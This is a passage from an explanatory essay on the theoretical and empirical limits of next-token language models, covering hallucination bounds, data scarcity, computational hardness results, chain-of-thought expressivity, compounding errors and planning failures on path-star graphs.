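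The right-hand column supports the other side. A skill needed once every ten million tokens on average still comes up over a million times in 15 trillion tokens, and the penalty for lacking it is large each time. Gradient descent responds to those penalties as they occur, so the skill can still provide a training signal even if it barely affects the average loss. Whether the network learns the skill depends on its spare capacity and on whether learning part of the skill already helps.

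The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, about 2.44 bits per token, and it is an estimate of the entropy of the text. It doesn't show whether language models have a ceiling on ability, although people sometimes take it for one. If E is exactly the entropy, a model that reached it would have learned everything that helps to predict text, including the rare, difficult skill. E might also include something that this type of network can't learn at any size. But if the network couldn't learn that skill, E would be only a millionth of a bit higher, and nobody could detect the difference.

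### A measured "ceiling"

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of base models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion weights. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, even though the loss on these questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1. Accuracy on plain arithmetic did rise, from 2.4% to 31%.

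The flat line is weak evidence of a ceiling. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A lower score suggests a problem with how the models handled the format, such as a habit of favoring certain letters. The loss figures also suggest this. If each answer was a single letter and Marín used natural logarithms, a loss of 2.1 means that the right letter typically got a probability of about 12%, roughly half the 25% it would get from an even guess. The larger models may just have become more likely to answer with one of the four letters. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models start from MMLU scores of 50% and 44%, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at 20%.

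Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and says the results show limits of "specific implementations, not paradigm failures". Later models of the same general type do far better on MMLU, so the method wasn't limited to the scores Marín found. The paper does show that a falling loss doesn't guarantee a higher score on any particular test.

The arithmetic result shows the reverse, since models learn the skill even though sums are a small part of ordinary text. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described many such abilities, some of which seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the scoring. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%, one at 80% scores 11%, and one at 95% scores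 60%. The score seems to jump even though the skill improved steadily. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, training was rewarding partial progress long before anyone noticed the skill. A skill that doesn't improve prediction until the model has mastered all of it would be much harder to learn this way.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts can't be worked out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adam Kalai's birthday. When the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give the date only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such confident falsehoods "hallucinations".

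Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that prediction training leads to these errors even when every statement in the training text is true. They used Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text belong to people whose birthday appears there exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. A good predictor has to match this proportion, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will belong to such people. It has to guess these dates, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong.

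Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For birthdays m is 364, so if s is 20% and N is a billion, the error rate is at least 18.9% minus δ. According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), only s and δ matter much with realistic amounts of data. Log loss pushes δ towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

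The theorem uses the facts a model has seen only once to estimate how many facts it has never seen. It doesn't prove that a model can't remember something it has seen once. It also doesn't apply to every error a model might make. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid the errors by giving up calibration. They found that the answer depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If it gives them any, it will very probably produce falsehoods, and more data alone won't prevent this. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't prove that models can't safely say anything new. The assumption is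 reasonable for birthdays but false for mathematics, where a reader can often work out which of two new statements follows from the old ones.

This is a limit on recalling arbitrary facts. People have it too, but they usually admit when they don't know something, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues stress that the errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They partly blame benchmarks for the hallucinations that persist after further training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores higher by guessing.

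### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can reuse the same text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary by the research group behind the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on more text than is efficient for their size. (At 4.79 characters per token, 300 trillion tokens is about 14 times LeCun's figure for the internet. By that estimate, a child would have to look around for over 50 years to take in as many bytes.)

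The window has now opened, and *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (爱范儿, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, still gave the same dates in August 2026. It also describes how AI can reduce the supply of new text. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 as people asked chatbots instead. The shortage is worse in some languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets.

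To find more text, AI companies are buying used books in bulk, in orders of up to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026. Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data", but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes that framing. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers only public text, not private messages, company records or medical files. Developers could learn a lot from these if they had the right to use them.

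### Making more data

Villalobos and colleagues name three ways to keep improving language models when human text runs short: generating synthetic data, learning from other fields where data is plentiful, and learning more from each token.

Synthetic data means text that models or other programs write for training. Training on it can make later models lose rare information. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about it, and no later model in the chain could recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss, called "model collapse", in *Nature* in 2024. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) connects it with a Pew Research Center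 finding that more than a third of web pages published since the launch of ChatGPT show signs of AI authorship. The danger comes mainly from indiscriminately replacing human text with synthetic text. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a newer study that also found a gradual decline, and a method for containing it.

A model trained only on its own output can't learn anything new about the world unless something outside the model checks that output. A proof checker, for example, rejects invalid proofs, so the ones that remain contain information that the model's guesses didn't. Programs can also generate problems that are easier to set than to solve, such as factoring. Developers can add these problems to the training data to raise a rare skill's share from one token in ten million to one in ten thousand, which makes it count a thousand times as much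 in the average loss. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) objects that nobody can verify synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and that it lacks the variety of human language. Both objections are fair for history or ethics but much weaker for mathematics and programming. Silver and Sutton add that any fixed method of generating data will soon produce problems that are too easy for an improving system, so the problems have to get harder as it learns.

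The obvious reply to LeCun is to train models on pictures and video too. He doubts this would fix much if developers still cut the images into tokens and train the model to predict them, which in his experience "doesn't work that well". Studies of models trained on images have had mixed results. A better test would be to train two models on the same text, give only one of them video as well, and ask both about physical situations that nobody has written about.

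## What a next-token predictor can compute

Even with all the data it could use, a model would still have to calculate each next token, and some tokens take far more calculation than others. Researchers can state the resulting limits as theorems, which is rare in the dispute over what language models can do. But most of these theorems assume that certain problems are computationally hard, and some of those assumptions were challenged in 2026.

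### The chain rule

If computation is free, predicting one token at a time rules nothing out. The reason is the chain rule of probability. For a text of three tokens, it is

p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

where the bar means "given". The rule holds for every distribution over texts, so for any way of writing, however carefully planned, some set of next-token probabilities reproduces it exactly. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a program can't write a well-planned essay because it chooses one word at a time. The right probabilities for the first word already reflect how essays of that kind go on.

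Suppose again that a writer multiplies two of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. The line "21 = 3 × 7" has a probability of 1/6, because the product is 21 one time in six and determines the rest of the line. If the writer puts the primes first, as in "3 × 7 = 21", the chain rule gives 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, which is also 1/6. The chain rule doesn't measure the computation needed to predict each line, which is factoring for the first and only multiplication for the second.

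### Easy in one direction, hard in the other

Arnon and colleagues study "sequential samplers", which are series of circuits that write a text one token at a time. Each circuit reads everything written so far, uses some fresh random bits, and outputs the next token. The circuits must be efficient, meaning that their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text, but are otherwise unrestricted. The designer may even know the target distribution perfectly, so any limit on these samplers would hold for every efficient architecture, regardless of training.

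The limits come from one-way functions. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that no efficient program given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Suppose each text in a collection consists of f(X) followed by X, where X is a random string of bits. A program can easily write such a text in reverse order by picking X at random and then computing f(X).

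Generating these pairs from left to right is hard. Suppose an efficient sampler could do it exactly. Then anyone could reverse f at a value y by giving the sampler y as the start of a text and letting it continue. The sampler's output depends only on the text so far, so it would continue this y as if it had generated y itself, by adding an X that fits. That would reverse f, which is supposed to be impossible. An imperfect sampler whose KL divergence from the true pairs is at most d bits would still reverse f with a probability of at least 2⁻ᵈ. For a sampler within 10 bits, that probability is at least about 1 in 1,000, which is far too high if f is one-way and X is long.

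The result concerns reproducing the whole distribution. A model asked for any 301-digit number followed by its prime factors could meet the request without producing a typical example, by writing 10³⁰⁰, whose prime factors are 2 and 5, each repeated 300 times.

### Text that only looks random

Arnon and colleagues also give a general test for which distributions an efficient sampler can generate from left to right. The test uses the difference between how random a text is and how random it looks.

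A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose it turns 256 random bits into a million. The long string has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But an efficient predictor can do no better than treat each new bit as a coin flip, so the string appears to have about a million bits of entropy. This apparent entropy is called "next-block pseudoentropy". It adds up, across positions, the most entropy the next token could have, given the true text so far, while no efficient test could distinguish it from the real next token. The gap between the pseudoentropy and the real entropy is about 999,744 bits here.

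The theorem builds on 2012 work by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng. It shows that an efficient sampler can reproduce a distribution from left to right with a small KL divergence if and only if this gap is small. No amount of training can produce such a sampler if the gap is large. A small gap guarantees that one exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

This complicates the split of the log loss into entropy and KL divergence. A better model can always reduce the KL divergence in principle, but there may be a part that no efficient model can remove. For example, web pages contain encrypted strings, which are predictable with the key but look like noise without it. Researchers who estimate the entropy by extrapolating from the losses of real models would count the loss on such strings as entropy. Nobody knows how large this part of the KL divergence is for ordinary prose.

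### Hidden memory and writing in any order

A person can easily write "21 = 3 × 7" from left to right by choosing 3 and 7 first and remembering them while writing the product. To model this, Arnon and colleagues let each circuit pass k bits of private memory to the next. They then show how to replace this sampler with one that passes no memory. At each step, the replacement runs the original circuits many times and keeps the memories from runs that match the text so far, as an estimate of what the original sampler would have in memory. It picks one of these memories at random and uses it to write the next token.

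The replacement circuit is about 2ᵏ times as large, multiplied by some smaller factors, where k is the number of bits of memory. For 10 bits, 2ᵏ is about 1,000, which is feasible. For 40 bits it is about a trillion, and for a single 300-digit prime, which takes about 1,000 bits to store, it is around 10³⁰⁰. They also prove that any method that estimates the memory purely from samples needs a number of samples proportional to 2ᵏ. This doesn't rule out a smaller replacement that avoids estimating the memory.

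Language models keep many numbers from one token to the next to save time, but these don't count as private memory, because the model could recompute them from the text. A chain of thought hidden from the reader does work as private memory for the final answer, and it can be thousands of tokens long. The model can choose two primes there, multiply them, and then write the product before the primes in its answer. This lets it produce examples without factoring, but if someone else supplies the product, the model still has to factor it.

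Another way round the limit is to write in a different order. An "insertional" sampler can put each new token anywhere in the text, as a 2019 design called the Insertion Transformer does. It can write X first and then insert f(X) in front of it, which reproduces the pairs exactly. It can even write the output of some pseudorandom generators, which no efficient sampler without a large memory can do in any order fixed in advance. The construction has three steps:

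1. Write a long row of random bits in groups. Whether each group has an odd or even number of ones gives one bit of the seed.
2. Add the generator's output for that seed to the end, working out the seed again from the groups at each step.
3. Insert one more random bit next to each bit in the original row, randomly choosing the left or the right side. Nobody can now tell which bits were there first, so the seed is hidden.

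Under a stronger hardness assumption, an ordinary program can still efficiently write some texts that an insertional sampler without private memory cannot.

### Whether the hard problems are still hard

All these limits assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Cryptography depends on the same assumption, and AI systems have been testing it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July the company's researchers used a Claude model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

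On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced something more serious. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't published their methods or named the systems affected, so outsiders have had to guess. The US National Security Agency had issued an advisory three days before the announcement. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from it that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, might be safe for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency was already recommending the same alternatives before the discovery. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*,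 quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and who advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

Factoring is therefore a less reliable example of a hard problem than it was a year ago, but the theorems need only a single one-way function of any kind. Anthropic and OpenAI state that the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic had also found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind the new generation of cryptography, but Valsorda calls that result completely theoretical. Even losing all public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, wouldn't by itself overturn the theorems. Computer scientists call a world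 with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography "Minicrypt", after a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions it as one way the search for new public-key systems could fail.

If no one-way functions existed, the limit would disappear. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that if every efficient function were easy to reverse on typical inputs, efficient samplers could write from left to right anything that an efficient program can write in any order. Arnon and colleagues call this hypothesis unreasonable because it would make cryptography impossible, but they acknowledge that it could turn out to be true.

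### What a fixed number of layers can do

Sequential samplers may use any efficient circuit, but real language models are more restricted. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every position using information from that position and the ones before it. A longer text gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same, so the network can't perform more sequential steps before producing a token.

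Suppose five people sit in five chairs and a text lists many changes of seat, such as "the people in chairs 1 and 4 swap". The obvious way to work out who ends up where is to follow the changes one by one. A faster method combines neighboring changes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 changes take only 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows as the list gets longer, while the number of layers in a language model stays the same.

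Earlier work, summarized in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), showed that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates can take majority votes. Under standard conjectures, the class excludes the seating problem, working out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, and deciding whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C".

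This limit, too, holds only under standard conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). The limit needs no conjecture if the network stores each internal number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Such a network can't even tell in general whether a string has more ones than zeros.

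"In general" means for strings of every length, but real models can only read texts up to some maximum length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Combining that many changes of seat in pairs would take 18 rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. A model could therefore solve the seating problem for any list it can read, if training had found the fast method. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the problem with facts and rules.

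### More steps from a chain of thought

A transformer that writes before it answers can read back what it has written, so each token adds another pass through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, depending on how many tokens the model writes for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
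| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way streets |
| About n | The seating problem and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the larger numbers of tokens, the proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. The network finds the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up the moves so far to get that position, then looking up what the machine last wrote there. A chain of t tokens can therefore carry out t steps of any program for such a machine.

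The proof assumes a slightly idealized transformer and shows only that suitable weights exist. The chain can also become too long for the model. An algorithm that takes n² steps would need a million tokens for an input of length 1,000, about four times the 256,000 that the example model can hold. Still, trained networks show the predicted benefit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on problems that are hard to do in parallel, including combining rearrangements as in the seating problem. The gains were largest for networks with few layers.

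A model can also take the extra steps internally, without writing them out as words. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a reasoning task that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only with a chain of thought. A transformer can also solve the task directly if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Other designs run the same layers several times before writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), this can replace a chain of thought for any calculation that doesn't involve chance, with no more repetitions than the chain has steps.

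### Learning any procedure from worked steps

These results concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, but *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even an extremely simple predictor can learn a great deal if its training text includes the intermediate steps.

Malach's simplest predictor is linear, which means that it scores each possible next token by adding up weighted contributions from the earlier tokens. A linear predictor can't directly compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. But it can if it first writes an intermediate token c:

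1. Write c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and c = 0 otherwise.
2. Write the answer 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each line needs only a weighted sum and a threshold. If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0, which is correct. Longer chains of such steps can carry out any computer program. Because the training text shows every intermediate token, the predictor can learn each step as a separate, easy problem. Malach proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor will learn a close approximation.

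The intermediate steps can make learning much easier. Suppose a rule depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, and a learner has to find which of 50 bits the rule uses. If it sees only inputs and final answers, gradient descent and similar methods need on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. With a handful of intermediate tokens in each example, the problem becomes easy. Malach calls the number of tokens needed the "length complexity" of a problem and shows that, for rules of this kind, a more complex predictor can use fewer tokens but takes much longer to train.

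Malach trained a network to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out every step. The network had 775 million weights and no attention, the mechanism transformers use to gather information from other positions. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, while GPT-4 got 5.3%. GPT-4 hadn't trained on that step-by-step layout, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result shows how much a simple network can learn from the right examples.

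The theorem requires training texts that show each step of the procedure the predictor is to learn, so whoever produces them must already have that procedure. Malach argues that if any computer program could amount to general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. That follows, but nobody knows how to write the data. The result is strong evidence that the prediction objective doesn't limit which procedures a model can learn. Human text can still limit this, because people rarely write down all their steps. A published proof, for instance, usually leaves out the failed attempts that came before it.

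### What the limits mean in practice

These limits don't restrict language models to human level. People can't reverse one-way functions either, and a mathematician who had to name the final seating as soon as the list ended would do worse than a transformer. Both do better when they can write down intermediate steps. A language model can also write a short program and run it, and then the number of layers in the network hardly matters as long as the program is right.

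These theorems also don't explain every failure on long problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move is easy to work out from the current position, so neither one-way functions nor a shortage of layers can explain why models go wrong after 50 moves.

The limits matter most when a model has to give its conclusion before its reasons. If a prompt asks for "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation, and the model has no chain of thought, it has to do all the work that affects the verdict in the forward pass that produces that one word. Human writing often puts the theorem before the proof and the summary before the report, but the writers have already done the work. A model that learns to write in the same order needs a place to do its own work first, such as a chain of thought.

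Some problems stay hard even when a model has plenty of room to write. Cao and Vempala give the example of finding a combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. No known method is fast on all such formulas, but checking a proposed answer is quick. A model that often guesses wrong can therefore still be useful if it makes many attempts and a simple program throws out the failures.

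## Whether training on the next token finds the right solution

A proof that some set of weights would solve a problem is little help if training doesn't find those weights. Even a well-trained model has to reach the end of a long answer without going wrong. Yann LeCun argues that language models can't do this reliably, because every token they write is another chance to make a mistake.

### Errors that build up

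LeCun set out the argument on slides at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with a probability of

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Training can lower e, but LeCun doesn't think it can reach zero, so a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

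Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra but points to two assumptions behind it: that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun's slides state that errors are independent, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls a 2024 interview in which LeCun called this a strong assumption. Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model goes off track with a probability of 1% per token, as before, but once off track has a 10% chance of getting back at each later token:

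| Tokens written | On track, with no recovery | On track, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

Reasoning models do recover from mistakes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model can write a wrong answer in its chain of thought and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun could reply that such a text never left the set of correct answers, since a correct ending was still possible. The formula then holds, but e is only the chance per token of a mistake that the model never repairs, and there is no reason to think this is near 1%. A model that is right half the time after writing 10,000 tokens has an e of about 0.007%.

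Some models make very few errors even without corrections. The 100-pair River Crossing puzzle that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved in tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues takes at least 133 crossings. If each crossing took ten tokens to write and e were 1%, the chance of a correct list would be less than one in 600,000. The formula is still a reason for caution about tasks where one error makes the whole answer wrong, such as listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

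In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan object that the argument about accumulating errors concerns only how a model carries out a plan. A model whose errors build up may still have learned to predict each token almost perfectly, and a program that checks its steps and backtracks could correct the answer. They worry more about tasks where training never produces an accurate predictor.

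### A puzzle that is easy backward

Their example is a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central point. Frydenlund (2024) draws a small one with numbered points in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. The center is 4, and the arms are 4→8→2→7, 4→5→10→6 and 4→9→1→3. The model receives the nine links in random order, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

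The puzzle is easy to solve backward. The only link to 7 comes from 2, and the only link to 2 comes from 8. Going forward, three links leave 4, and finding the right one requires tracing the path back from 7. The model therefore has to work out the whole path before it writes the 8.

Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, so the model always has the correct preceding tokens. When it predicts the 2, it already has the 8, and only one link leaves 8, so it only needs to look up that link. The same trick works for every point after the 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that got its answers from its questioners.

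Once the model has learned the trick, predicting the later points no longer trains it to trace the path backward. Only choosing the 8 does, and a network that gets three of the four backward steps right still ends up at the wrong point, with a loss no better than if it had guessed. If each step had ten possible operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations would lower the loss, and the loss from the others would not help training find it.

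Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These were a large version of GPT-2, a smaller transformer, and Mamba, a network with a different design. On nearly every shape, the networks learned the training examples perfectly and then chose an arm at random on new graphs. The table gives the results for GPT-2:

| Arms | Points on each path | Guessing | Ordinary training | Path written backward | Teacherless training |
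|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

To check for the cheat, they put a randomly chosen arm's first point into the answer and let the networks continue. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Errors hardly built up, even on paths of 40 points, so LeCun's argument doesn't explain the failure.

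In teacherless training, a meaningless placeholder replaces the earlier points of the answer, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 learned the later points first, which suggests it was working backward. But networks are hard to train this way. GPT-2 failed on the longest paths and on the graphs with the most arms, and the two smaller networks nearly always failed.

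### How far the failure extends

Later experiments show that next-token prediction fails on this planning task only under some conditions. Frydenlund reproduced the failure and found, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had, that training only on the first step of the path doesn't help, because it removes the cheat but leaves the all-or-nothing problem in place. But when Frydenlund put the question before the graph and kept each arm's links together and in order, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 training runs, on graphs with up to five arms. In a later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund blames the failure on too much supervision and gives several ways for ordinary language models to solve the task.

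The number of steps matters too. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models to name only the first point of the path, without writing anything beforehand. They counted a model as successful at a given length if it did detectably better than chance:

- A tiny transformer trained from scratch could plan three steps ahead.
- GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both with extra training on the puzzle, managed five.
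- GPT-5.4, with examples in its prompt and its reasoning mode off, managed seven.

The two results are consistent, because the shortest paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment had four steps, just beyond what the tiny transformer could learn. Models trained on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight steps. So the networks could carry out longer plans than they could discover in training.

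The reason seems to be that each model was trained on puzzles of a single length. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Ordinary text is probably more like the mixture, since it contains easy and hard versions of many problems. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward steps before answering, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

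Where the network gets the graph also matters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues used one huge star instead of a new graph in every prompt. The networks learned its links one at a time, in both directions, and practiced finding the first step on three quarters of the arms. On the remaining arms, they chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 points. They did so even without any training on the later steps.

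The network's lists of numbers for points on the same arm had become similar. It could therefore pick the neighbor of the center most similar to the goal, without tracing up to ten links backward. Nobody trained it to arrange the points this way. A plain table of links would have fitted the training data equally well, and in small versions of the task gradient descent found such a table much sooner. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can explain the arrangement in a very simple network, but not yet in transformers.

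### Predicting more than one token

Another remedy keeps teacher forcing but changes what the network has to predict. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a transformer extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. The transformer used these outputs only in training and still wrote one token at a time. On two-arm graphs with five points on each path, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data they used. When they trained the model to predict one extra token, accuracy reached 100% with half a million examples.

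They worked out why for a path of only three points, where the token after next is the goal given in the prompt. Learning to predict that token teaches the network's first layer to pick out the goal. Its second layer can then look up the point that leads there, which is the next token. Ordinary training doesn't reward picking out the goal until the second layer can use it, but the extra output rewards that step separately.

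The benefit of multi-token training varies by task. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number, predicting seven tokens at a time raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. When the task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, it raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. Huang and colleagues also tried a branching tree, in which every step is a real choice and the cheat doesn't work. Ordinary training learned this task given enough data, but it usually needed more data than multi-token training did.

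Some developers, including DeepSeek with its V3 model, already train models this way. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) instead trains a network to predict its own next inner state, which worked on every star graph in the study, including those where multi-token methods failed. Diffusion language models, another alternative, fill in blanks in any order. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they came close to perfect accuracy on five-arm graphs, while the next-token model was still at chance.

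### Punchlines and plot twists

Unlike the star puzzle, many tasks that need planning have more than one right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this riddle as an example: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes up the riddle needs the punchline first, even though it comes last, because it connects shoes with spies.

The researchers turned this into a task with a made-up family tree. Each training example lists two children and then their parent, and the model has to produce new examples. Writing the parent first would make this easy, since the model could then name any two of that parent's children. Because the children come first, the model has to choose a parent before it writes anything. They scored a model by the share of its outputs that followed the pattern, didn't appear in the training data and didn't repeat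 each other. On four tasks of this general kind, teacherless training gave a model with 2 billion weights a higher score than ordinary training, and the model copied less of its training data.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the weakness as inefficient use of data, not as something next-token training can't overcome. They also found a remedy that doesn't change the training objective. They put a random string of characters at the start of each training example, and a new one when they used the model. This produced varied and original outputs even when the model always chose its top token. They guess that the string lets the model commit to one idea at the start instead of weighing every possible idea at each token.

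Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause similar trouble. In their example, the hero's friend Bob turns traitor, and later reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. An author has to know Bob's secret before writing the betrayal. During training, a model sees the betrayal before it predicts the explanation, so it may learn to explain twists without learning to plan them. They expect such a model to invent arbitrary twists and then force a resolution. They didn't test this, and they admit the failure may not extend to ordinary text. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), cites evidence that models trained to predict one token at a time form inner states for longer units and plan further ahead than their output suggests. A reasoning model can also decide on Bob's secret in its chain of thought, much as the path-finding models wrote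 out the backward steps.

### What the lowest loss guarantees

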